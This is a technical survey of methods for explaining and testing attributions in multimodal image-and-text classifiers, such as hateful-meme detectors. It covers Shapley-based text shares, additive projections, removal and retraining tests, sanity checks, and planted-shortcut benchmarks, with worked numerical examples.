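Researchers often want one number for how much a classifier relies on each kind of input. Traditionally, they hide the picture and measure how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that this test can miss a model's use of the picture. Suppose a model must decide whether a caption matches a photograph, and it correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog. If the photograph is replaced with a blank image, the model will reject the caption again. Accuracy hasn't changed, so the photograph appears not to matter, even if the model compared it with the caption the first time.

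Their alternative uses attributions instead of accuracy:

text share = Σ|φ| over the words ÷ Σ|φ| over the words and image patches

The absolute value bars mean that a word counts as much when it lowers the score as when it raises it. Parcalabescu and Frank estimated the Shapley values from a sample of masked versions, in which they replaced removed words with mask tokens and removed image patches with black. This took 2 to 15 seconds per image-text pair on one graphics card, depending on the model.

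In tests of matching captions to photographs, the text share was 35.5% for the transformer LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP, and between 57% and 64% for four versions of ALBEF, another transformer. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on pictures or text, and the answer seems to depend on the model. It also depends on the task, since LXMERT's share rose to 51.5% when it answered questions about pictures. The text share doesn't measure accuracy. The ALBEF version trained to answer questions had a text share of about 64%, even though it classified matching and mismatched captions the same way almost every time.

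All three classifiers in the table above have a text share of exactly 50%, so we can't tell from CLIP's 50.3% whether it combines the picture with the caption or adds up separate contributions from each. The share also depends on how the software divides the picture. If it splits a skunk in two and the classifier needs both halves, the text share falls from 50% to 33%. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this problem by matching the number of patches to the length of the text, which usually meant 16 patches.

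In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) applied the method to classifiers trained on three meme datasets: Hateful Memes, a set of misogynistic memes called MAMI, and HarMeme, which covers COVID-19 and US politics. Text received 83% of the attribution on average. When they added automatically generated descriptions of the pictures to the memes' text and trained again, the text share fell to 52%, even though the descriptions are themselves text. They infer that the descriptions drew the classifier's attention to matching parts of the picture. But the more even split came with worse classification. On Hateful Memes, macro-F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.48 when both training and test memes had descriptions.

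The 83% deserves some caution because it comes from only one of the three designs they tested, a network that joins features from separate text and image encoders. The algorithm printed in the paper also adds signed attributions, while MM-SHAP adds absolute values. Suppose the words total +0.5 and two image patches have +0.3 and −0.2. The text share is 50% with absolute values but 83% with signed ones, because the patches partly cancel. If the researchers' code follows the printed algorithm, the figure could considerably overstate the role of text.

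Their other experiments support the same conclusion without using Shapley values. They took 100 hateful memes showing well-known people and made harmless versions by changing either the person (such as replacing Adolf Hitler with Anne Frank) or the text. The classifier trained on Hateful Memes reached a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the memes with changed text but only 0.43 on those with changed pictures, which it tended to label the same as before. They also tested a text-only model, trained on nine collections of hateful posts, on unseen memes. It averaged 0.51, about as well as the image-and-text classifiers did on datasets they weren't trained on (0.47 to 0.55).

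Hee and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about Hateful Memes in 2022. They added up the sizes of the gradients for each kind of input and got 7.7 for the picture and 3.0 for the text in VisualBERT, and 4.1 and 3.2 in ViLBERT, a similar model. They concluded that the picture contributes more, but also noted that their models received 100 image regions and an average of only 14 words per meme. Dividing the VisualBERT totals by these counts gives roughly 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, which reverses the order.

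These results don't necessarily conflict, though their headline findings seem to, because the models differ and a gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes. The swapped photographs are better evidence of whether a classifier uses the picture than either total is.

### Removing the interaction

A share divides up the credit, but it can't show whether a classifier would make more mistakes without its interactions. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test this directly. Their method, EMAP, replaces a trained classifier with its closest additive version, in which every text has a fixed score, every image has a fixed score, and the output is their sum:

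1. Take N memes and run the classifier on all N² pairings of their texts and images, including mismatched ones.
2. Average each text's scores over all the images, and each image's scores over all the texts.
3. For each original meme, add its text average to its image average and subtract the overall average.
4. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with that of the originals.

Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive model comes closer to the classifier's scores on those pairings, measured by squared error.

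Suppose we pair each of two captions, one with "smell" and one without, with each of two pictures, one with the skunk and one without. The skunk classifier's scores average 0.5 for the caption with "smell" and 0.1 for the other. The pictures have the same averages, and the overall average is 0.3. EMAP therefore gives the complete meme 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, a meme with one part 0.3, and a meme with neither −0.1. Equally weighted LIME gives the same predictions because both methods solve the same least-squares problem here. If a score above 0.5 means "mean", all four labels stay the same, so EMAP would show no loss of accuracy even though the classifier depends entirely on the combination.

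Suppose the neutral caption is replaced with "I picked these for your funeral", which is a threat beside roses and nonsense beside a skunk. Each caption is now mean with one picture and harmless with the other. If the classifier gets all four memes right, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, every average is 0.5, so EMAP gives every meme 0.5 and its scores contain no information about the label.

Hessel and Lee worked out how common such cases are. If the text and the image each have one yes-or-no feature, an additive model can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules. The two exceptions, like the funeral example, depend on whether the features match. With three features on each side, they sampled more than 5 million random rules and found none that an additive model could fit perfectly.

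EMAP lowers accuracy on tasks designed to need both inputs. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs in which the same question often has different answers for different pictures. Hessel and Lee then tried seven tasks built from ordinary social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the intent of an Instagram post. On six of them, EMAP made essentially no difference to the best interactive model's score. On the seventh, which concerned how a tweet's picture relates to its text, the score fell by 2.4 points.

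On one of the sentiment tasks, a model capable of interactions reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a linear additive model. The additive version of the better model still reached 80.7%, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from better use of the text and the image separately. A researcher who compared only the first two scores might have credited the interactions.

Hessel and Lee note that a result of "no loss" could have several explanations. The tasks might not need interactions, the models might need more data to learn them, or the image and text encoders might be too weak to supply anything worth combining. The skunk example adds another possibility, that the classifier does compute an interaction but an additive rule gives the same labels on those memes. EMAP tests one model on one dataset, so "no loss" means only that the labels there didn't depend on the interaction.

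Pairing every text with every image also takes a lot of computation. A sample of 500 memes requires 250,000 pairings, though a model that keeps text and image separate until the end needs to encode each one only once. The method avoids gray rectangles and mask tokens, since every caption and picture is real. But many of the pairings would never occur in practice, so the validity condition is still a concern.

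### Measuring the interaction

*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses the part of the classifier's scores that EMAP discards. It subtracts the additive scores from the classifier's scores and calls the remainder the multimodal interaction. For the complete skunk meme, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. DIME then runs LIME on the additive part and on the interaction, once for the image and once for the text, which produces four sets of highlights instead of two.

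Lyu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a glass table with a bottle on it and the question "What is the table made of?" LXMERT answers "glass". Ordinary LIME highlights both the table and the bottle. DIME's image-only highlights cover all the glass objects, and its interaction highlights cover just the table, which suggests that the model connected the question to the right object. In other cases, the model answered correctly without making that connection. It gave the right color for a dog's paws, but the interaction highlights fell on a nearby cat that was also white. Lyu and colleagues counted 8 such coincidences among 118 examples.

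DIME was tested on an artificial task with a known answer. Each input was a pair of lists of ten numbers, and the label depended on the sum of all the numbers plus the products of matching entries. DIME's additive highlights correlated at 0.98 with the true additive contributions, and its interaction highlights at about 0.95 with the products. Plain LIME mixed the two, and its correlations with each were between 0.63 and 0.70. This is good evidence that the separation works when the interaction is simple and the network has learned the task almost perfectly (97.3% accuracy).

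The DIME study with people is weaker. Five annotators judged whether LXMERT had relied on the text, the image, the interaction or a mixture for 52 questions. With DIME, their average confidence rose from 2.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they agreed more often. But they always saw the LIME highlights first. Nobody knew the correct answers either, so the study can't show that they were right more often.

DIME takes N² runs to set up, then N runs for each altered copy that LIME makes. With three kinds of input, setup takes N³ runs.

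InterSHAP needs far less computation for two kinds of input because it treats the whole picture as one part and the whole text as another, so four runs per example are enough. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the share of the model's overall behavior that comes from interactions. The calculation removes each part's half of the interaction term from its Shapley value, which leaves 0 for each part in the skunk classifier and 0.4 for each part in the additive one. InterSHAP is therefore 100% for the skunk classifier and 0% for the additive one.

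Researchers use InterSHAP to check whether a training method makes a model combine its inputs more. Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InfMasking*, hide random portions of each input's features during training so that the model can't rely on one input alone, and report that the interaction's share rises. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also uses the score to support its training method, on two datasets with 15 random seeds. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a study of brain tumors, found evidence that models mostly added the signals from their inputs, although those inputs were tissue images and gene activity, not text.

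A low share doesn't necessarily mean that a model barely combines its inputs, because the overall score could hide strong interactions on individual memes. *MSCR* (2026) defines the score by averaging the interactions over the whole dataset and then taking absolute values, so one meme with an interaction of +0.8 and another with −0.8 would cancel to zero. It would be worth publishing the spread as well as the average.

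InterSHAP also doesn't identify which word interacts with which part of the picture. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates an interaction term for every pair of a word and an image patch, averaged over sampled combinations of the other words and patches, and displays the results as one heatmap per word. On a laptop, this took 17.5 seconds per example with 32 samples and 70 seconds with 128. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that heatmaps of separate contributions miss interactions, and measures interactions in models like CLIP with a different averaging scheme.

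Wang and Wang's evidence for MultiSHAP consists mostly of individual examples. When a model wrongly said that a bottle top was orange, the grid showed strong positive interactions between the question and colorful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator, which is a helpful clue to the error. Their summary number, the proportion of interaction that is positive, is less helpful because a higher value doesn't mean better reasoning. In their six question-answering examples, it was 0.54, 0.57 and 0.41 for correct answers and 0.46, 0.62 and 0.42 for wrong ones.

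Pairwise grids still refer only to things in the meme, but its point may be an idea that appears in neither the image nor the text. *SEMANTIFY* (Bandyopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Hateful Memes in which Integrated Gradients picked out "Mexican", "child" and "good", though the meme's hidden meaning was racist. Their system chooses keywords from a language model's whole vocabulary, so it can return "racism" or "slavery". They trained a second model to predict the classifier's label from the keywords alone. It reached an F1 of 65% with words from Integrated Gradients and up to 88% with theirs. However, their system keeps only keywords that lead the classifier to the same label, and a word like "racist" nearly states the label. On a score that corrects for this, their best result was 2.7, compared with almost exactly 0 for Integrated Gradients. The keywords are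 easier to understand, but the evidence that they are more faithful is weak.

### Are separate highlights misleading?

In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that researchers should stop using explanations designed for one kind of input on models that take several. The main example is a system that takes a chest X-ray and a clinical report and predicts pneumonia. One tool highlights regions of the lungs and another highlights words in the report. The system relied on the phrase "common cold" and ignored the X-ray, but a doctor looking at the highlights would assume that it had used the X-ray.

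This example is an illustration, and Agarwal reports no trained model, dataset or measurements for it. The paper's other figures do show output from real models, but each is a single case and none compares separate highlights with a joint explanation. One shows a model that combines text with graphs, and another shows how a text-only model completes a sentence about the capital of Texas. The figure most relevant to the argument shows an unstable explanation of a captioning model's output for one photograph, of a dog beside a bicycle. A tiny change to the picture left the caption the same but reordered the concepts that supposedly explained it, so that "memes" now ranked above "puppy".

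Agarwal also cites experiments by others. In one, Neo and colleagues found that removing the image tokens covering an object usually hurt a vision-language model more than removing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. This is evidence against those rankings, but the problem could be the gradients rather than the separate treatment of image and text.

The pneumonia example is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a system ignores the X-ray, hiding any part of it changes nothing, and every region has a Shapley value of zero. A tool that calculated both sets of highlights together and used one color scale would show a blank X-ray. The misleading heatmap appears if the software scales each map's colors to that map's own maximum, which makes even trivial values look bright. Reporting the text share would reveal the problem, as would rerunning the system with another patient's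 X-ray.

The argument that highlights miss interactions is much stronger, and it doesn't need an experiment. Three classifiers can have the same highlights but interaction terms of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, so one number per part can't describe how the parts combine. EMAP suggests that interactions seldom affect the labels on ordinary social media posts, but Hateful Memes contains many examples chosen because interactions affect their labels.

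Agarwal proposes three criteria for better explanations but doesn't test any method against them. First, if removing an input changes the output a lot, the explanation for that input must change too. Second, keeping only the highlighted parts should preserve the output, and removing them should change it. Third, small changes to the image or the text should not greatly alter the explanation of either.

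The skunk example shows a gap in the first two criteria. Removing the picture lowers the score by 0.8 in the classifier that needs both parts and by 0.4 in the one that adds them. In both, the skunk's attribution drops from 0.4 to 0, which satisfies the first criterion because that criterion allows the two changes to differ by a constant factor. The highlights also meet the second criterion, because keeping "smell" and the skunk preserves the score of 0.9 and removing either lowers it by at least 0.4. Ordinary Shapley highlights therefore pass both criteria for both classifiers, even though they are the same for each. The third criterion covers stability, not interactions. A criterion that tested interactions would require the explanation to predict what happens when the word and the skunk are removed separately and together, which is the agreement condition from Guide Labs with a larger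 set of interventions.

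## How can one test an explanation by removing parts of the input?

Researchers had been measuring both halves of Agarwal's second criterion for years. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text-only datasets, defined the measurements for a classifier's score f, an input x and a set of highlighted words r:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

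Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words behind the prediction lowers the score. They also have low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should produce nearly the same score. The term "sufficiency" is confusing, since highlights that are fully sufficient have a sufficiency of zero.

Suppose a tool highlights only "smell" in the skunk meme. The scores for the three imaginary classifiers from the previous section are:

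| Classifier | Whole meme | Without "smell" | Only "smell" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Adds | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Needs either | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The word is needed but isn't enough in the first row, while in the last row it is enough but isn't needed. If the tool also highlights the skunk, all three classifiers have a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0, so the measurements differ between the classifiers only when the highlights leave something out.

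Most tools produce a score for every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues removed (or kept) the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They also tested random highlights, which are a necessary comparison because deleting half of a text at random will usually lower the score too. These are their results for two of the datasets:

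| Source of highlights | Movie reviews: comprehensiveness | Movie reviews: sufficiency | Fact checking: comprehensiveness | Fact checking: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On fact checking, attention weights did barely better than random highlights. Yet on five of the seven datasets, attention agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked, which is another case of plausible highlights that aren't very faithful. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven. It has an advantage because it builds its highlights from how the classifier's output changes when words are missing, which is close to what the test measures.

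### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed removing an image's pixels gradually, from most to least important. The deletion curve plots the label's probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A small area under this curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

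Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on human judgment. A classifier might recognize a car partly by the road under it. An explanation that correctly highlighted the road would then be penalized if it were compared with a box that a person drew around the car.

The area under a deletion curve depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. If we remove "smell" and then the skunk, the score of the classifier that needs both falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at the first removal and stays there, which gives an area of 0.30. The area is 0.50 for the classifier that adds and 0.70 for the one that needs either. Removing the skunk first gives the same three areas, so no ranking could improve on them. We can therefore use deletion scores to compare two tools on the same classifier and inputs, but not to show that one classifier's explanations are more faithful than another's.

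The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the software restores an oval patch onto a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. They use blur for insertion because it avoids such sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant color, because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred region. They write that in deletion "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is an odd aim for a test of faithfulness, because a classifier can be fooled without removing anything it relied on.

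*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply concentrated highlights score better on deletion, while diffuse ones score better on insertion because they bring back more of the supporting detail. When the researchers made their own method's grid finer, its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. They prefer deletion because it starts with the real picture and its first steps stay close to it, whereas their version of insertion starts with a black image.

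### Is the classifier just confused?

A captioned meme with a gray rectangle over the animal is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the score falls, a rectangle over a patch of grass might have lowered it just as much. This is the main objection to removal tests and the reason for Guide Labs' validity condition.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on pictures altered in this way, reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it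 in that form.

Removing 90% of the pixels is extreme. The first few steps of a deletion curve remove far less, but the area under the curve includes the extreme steps too. Something similar may happen with text. On the reading-comprehension questions in *ERASER*, LIME's sufficiency score was −0.079, meaning the classifier was more confident given only the highlighted words than given the whole passage. The missing text may have been distracting, or the classifier may have been overconfident about an unfamiliar kind of input, and the score doesn't distinguish between these.

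### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels in every training and test picture by importance and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color. They then train five networks from scratch on the altered pictures for each setting and measure their accuracy. Since these networks have seen altered pictures throughout training, a drop in accuracy should no longer be explained by the pictures being unfamiliar. The experiment covered 18 ways of computing importance and required 540 altered datasets.

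Gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods clearly did better. Both compute importance for 15 noisy copies of each picture, then one averages the squares and the other takes the variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also ran ROAR, on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Removing 70% of the pixels, chosen using Integrated Gradients, did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy.

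These results look terrible for Integrated Gradients, but they may partly reflect a bias in ROAR toward smooth highlights. Neighboring pixels contain similar information, so if a tool highlights scattered pixels and those are removed, a new network can still use the ones in between. The CIFAR-10 researchers suspected something like this and blurred their own method's highlights, which raised its score to the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias toward blurry highlights in ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

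*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining can also let a new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a tool outlines the skunk perfectly and the software paints it gray, this leaves a skunk-shaped hole that the new network could learn to recognize. A more accurate outline would make the hole easier to recognize.

The most serious objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the tool explained. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model. Suppose a classifier detects mean memes by the word "smell", but nearly all of them also contain "stink". If we delete "smell" everywhere and train a new classifier, it will use "stink" and be just as accurate, so "smell" will look unimportant even though the original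 classifier relied on it.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They reply that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone. That is reasonable, but it means ROAR can support an explanation without being able to refute one, since the original classifier may have used the removed pixels even when accuracy does not drop.

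Their own artificial example illustrates the objection, though they use it to argue for retraining. Each input has 16 numbers that share a large random disturbance, and only four of them also contain a trace of the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good. But a linear model fitted to such data will normally use the 12 uninformative numbers to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The early fall in accuracy therefore correctly reflected that model's dependence on them. ROAR's result was also correct, but it described the data rather than the model.

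### Training on masked inputs

Another solution is to train the classifier on incomplete inputs beforehand, so that missing words are familiar. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs do this throughout the training of Steerling-8B. For each training text, the software picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and replaces each word or word fragment with a mask token with probability t, and the model learns to reconstruct the original. If every rate is equally likely and each word counts as one token, the six-word caption "love the way you smell today" would lose only the word "smell" in one masked copy out of 42 on average. Both light and heavy masking are common, so the model learns to treat a mask as missing information.

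A separate 2024 paper by Madsen and others applied the idea during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. This is more practical for most classifiers, but Guide Labs expects it to give weaker guarantees because fine-tuning modifies a model whose internal structure has already formed.

Unlike ROAR, this method uses only one model. The researcher trains it on masked inputs, explains it, runs the removal test on it and then puts it to use. ROAR trains new networks only for the test, and they may learn different cues from the model being explained. However, masked training has to come first, so it can't fix a removal test on a classifier that someone else has already trained. It may also change what the classifier learns. If the word "smell" is often masked in training, the model may learn to rely on "stink" as well.

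A meme classifier would have to be trained with both image regions and words hidden, in the combinations that the test will use. This training still wouldn't solve the problem of redundancy.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations by changing the model rather than the picture, because an explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and compared the highlights before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them, and compared its highlights with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used only image classifiers.

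When the researchers scrambled the network's layers, the highlights from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which computes gradients at a late layer, changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries gradients back through the network, failed because its highlights looked the same however many layers they scrambled. These highlights resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. They would not help a developer find faults in a classifier, even though they trace the animal neatly.

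The signs of Integrated Gradients' attributions changed almost as soon as the model's weights began to be randomized, so the rank correlation with the original attributions fell to zero. With the signs ignored, as in many displays, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The outline remained because the formula includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which, with a black baseline, makes a bright bird on a dark background show up whatever the gradients are.

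Adebayo and colleagues offer the test as grounds for rejecting a method, and passing it proves very little. A tool that colored pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass because its highlights would change completely whenever the weights changed, yet it would explain nothing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests a more realistic way to pass. Random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, so highlights may change simply because they are noisier.

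Failing the test isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task. The researchers put two objects in each picture and trained one network to classify the first object and another to classify the second. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for each network, and its highlights differed visibly from those for a random network. In ordinary photographs of a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector may both outline that object, which makes them hard to distinguish with the original test.

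### Removal tests on image-and-text models

Much of the recent work on models that handle both images and text still uses deletion and insertion. Chen and colleagues, who developed the LIMA search method, also report μFidelity, the correlation between the importance of a set of regions and the drop in score when the software removes them. These are their results for a version of CLIP on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs:

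| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 0.543 | 0.045 | 0.383 |
| RISE | 0.403 | 0.072 | 0.336 |
| HSIC | 0.357 | 0.066 | 0.437 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| Plain gradients | 0.154 | 0.080 | 0.365 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.114 |

RISE is Petsiuk and colleagues' attribution method, and HSIC is the one from *Making Sense of Dependence*. Both work by covering random parts of the picture. The strangest result is in the last row, where Integrated Gradients is almost the best method by deletion and the worst by insertion. This is probably because it highlights scattered pixels. Removing them covers the whole picture in specks, which quickly confuses the classifier, and restoring only them produces specks on a black background, which the classifier can't recognize. If so, both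 numbers mostly reflect how unusual the altered images are.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, tested models that answer questions about photographs. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, an existing tool called LLaVA-CAM had an insertion score of 0.765 and a deletion score of 0.774 for the model Qwen2.5-VL. If a tool ranked regions at random, the two scores would be equal on average, provided that both tests used the same fill for missing regions, because showing a random half of the picture produces the same kind of image whether regions are added or removed. By this measure, LLaVA-CAM did no better than chance. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the most helpful region, had an insertion score of 0.931 and a deletion score of 0.371.

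Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, explain single words in model-written captions. Their method, ERCR, uses the model's internal state at each part of the picture and doesn't search for masks. They report results after removing only 10%, 20% or 30% of the picture, because heavier masking produces unfamiliar images. With 10% removed, the log-probability of the word fell by 1.205 for the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 0.942 for the best earlier method they tested. If these are natural logarithms, the word typically kept about 30% of its original probability instead of 39%. ERCR also did best on the three other models in this test. This is fairly good evidence that ERCR ranks regions better than the earlier methods, since it doesn't select regions by their effect on the score.

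All three papers remove parts of the image and leave the text unchanged, so they don't show how well these methods would rank a meme's words against its image regions. Their models also mostly name objects or describe scenes.

### Grading a search on its own objective

LIMA and TRACE, the method Gu and colleagues introduce, search for the mask with the best score and are then tested on very similar measures. TRACE looks for a fixed number of regions that give the target answer the highest probability when everything else is blank. It tries random masks, keeps the best ones and samples more like them. The insertion score is the average of that same probability as the regions are restored. LIMA maximizes a weighted sum of four terms. The term with the largest weight, 20, measures how well the selected regions match the label on their own. The next, with a weight of 5, measures how badly the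 rest of the picture matches it. These two terms closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

A search is the right tool for finding which few regions, shown alone on black, best preserve the label, and its high score is a real finding about the model. But that score doesn't show that the method is more faithful in general. LIMA's usual 49 regions allow more than 500 trillion possible masks, and some will score well by accident, like the oval patch that resembles a balloon. A search for the highest score is much more likely to find such a mask than a tool that computes one set of highlights. LIMA includes a term for the model's confidence, meant to keep the masked pictures close to familiar ones, but its weight is only 0.05, and a model can be very confident in the label "balloon" when the picture contains no balloon.

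A clownfish photograph described by Chen and colleagues shows the difficulty. HSIC highlighted the fish, but the model, LanguageBind, didn't recognize it when shown only those regions. LIMA chose the fish and some of the background, and the model recognized it. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models process images differently from people. They may be right, but it is also possible that a fish cut out on black was too unfamiliar, and that LIMA found the extra regions that made the picture look normal again.

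The search methods' advantage shrinks on measurements further from their objectives. On ResNet-101, an image-only network, LIMA beat HSIC on insertion (0.654 against 0.445), but HSIC had the higher μFidelity (0.581 against 0.420). Chen and colleagues object that μFidelity suits models whose inputs have separate effects that add up, so it may undervalue a method designed to find combinations. Gu and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss. In their main experiments, TRACE used only the keep-only score. When they used TRACE's mask to start a greedy search on a version of CLIP, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 but deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. Insertion also improved slightly and deletion worsened on ResNet-101, but both improved slightly on POPE.

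The same concern applies to TRACE's most impressive result. In a test on 270 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, TRACE found a single mask that corrected the answer for 255, compared with 188 for LLaVA-CAM. But TRACE had searched for masks that made the correct answer more probable, and the test counted how often the answer became correct. The result shows that a correcting mask nearly always exists and that TRACE can find it, which could be useful for repairing errors, but not that the hidden regions caused the original mistakes. To check that, researchers need to know the cause independently of the search, for example by planting a feature in the training data and confirming that the model relies on it.

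## Do attribution tools find what a model is known to use?

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers and then checked whether attribution tools highlighted them. They used three English datasets with two labels each: single sentences from movie reviews, complete movie reviews, and Wikipedia comments marked toxic or not. To each dataset they added synthetic examples, which made it 20% larger. A synthetic example is an ordinary text with invented tokens inserted at random positions, and its label depends only on those tokens. They tried three kinds of shortcut:

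- **Single token.** The token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The second kind resembles the skunk meme, where "smell" matters only because of the skunk. The researchers also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, to make the models less likely to rely on just one token of a two-token shortcut.

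They trained BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network) and checked that both had learned the shortcuts. On test sets containing only synthetic examples, these models all reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Models trained without the invented tokens got 50%, the same as guessing, so the trained models could not have predicted the label from anything else in those texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points across the three shortcuts.

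If a shortcut has k tokens, a good tool should rank those tokens as its top k:

precision = (number of shortcut tokens among the top k) / k

Averaged over the three datasets, the precision of the main methods was:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
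| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The placeholder is an unknown-word marker for the LSTM and a mask token for BERT. All these methods do far better than random rankings, which scored at most 0.10 on any dataset. But the size of the gradient is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. LIME is the most consistent, though it still misses about a quarter of the tokens in two-token shortcuts.

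A precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the tool always finds one token and never the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also measured how far down the ranking both tokens had been found. For the LSTM on complete movie reviews, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had a precision of 0.67 on the token-in-context shortcut, but finding both tokens meant going 118 places down the ranking on average. A developer who read only the brightest highlights would often see just one of the two tokens.

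The ranks also suggest why gradient × input does so badly on BERT. On single sentences, it ranked the planted token first in 29% of texts, but the token's average rank was 17, worse than the 11 expected from random ranking. In the other 71%, the token must have averaged about 23rd place, which is close to last in sentences of about 20 tokens. The method apparently gave the token a large score nearly every time but often with the wrong sign, an error that can't occur when tokens are ranked by the size of the gradient, which has no sign.

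### The effect of the settings

For BERT on complete movie reviews, Integrated Gradients ranked the single planted token first in 99% of texts with mask tokens as the baseline, 59% with zeros and 28% with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space after a text. On single sentences, padding tokens did best at 79%, followed by mask tokens at 71% and zeros at 29%. So no single baseline can be recommended for BERT in general, let alone for other models.

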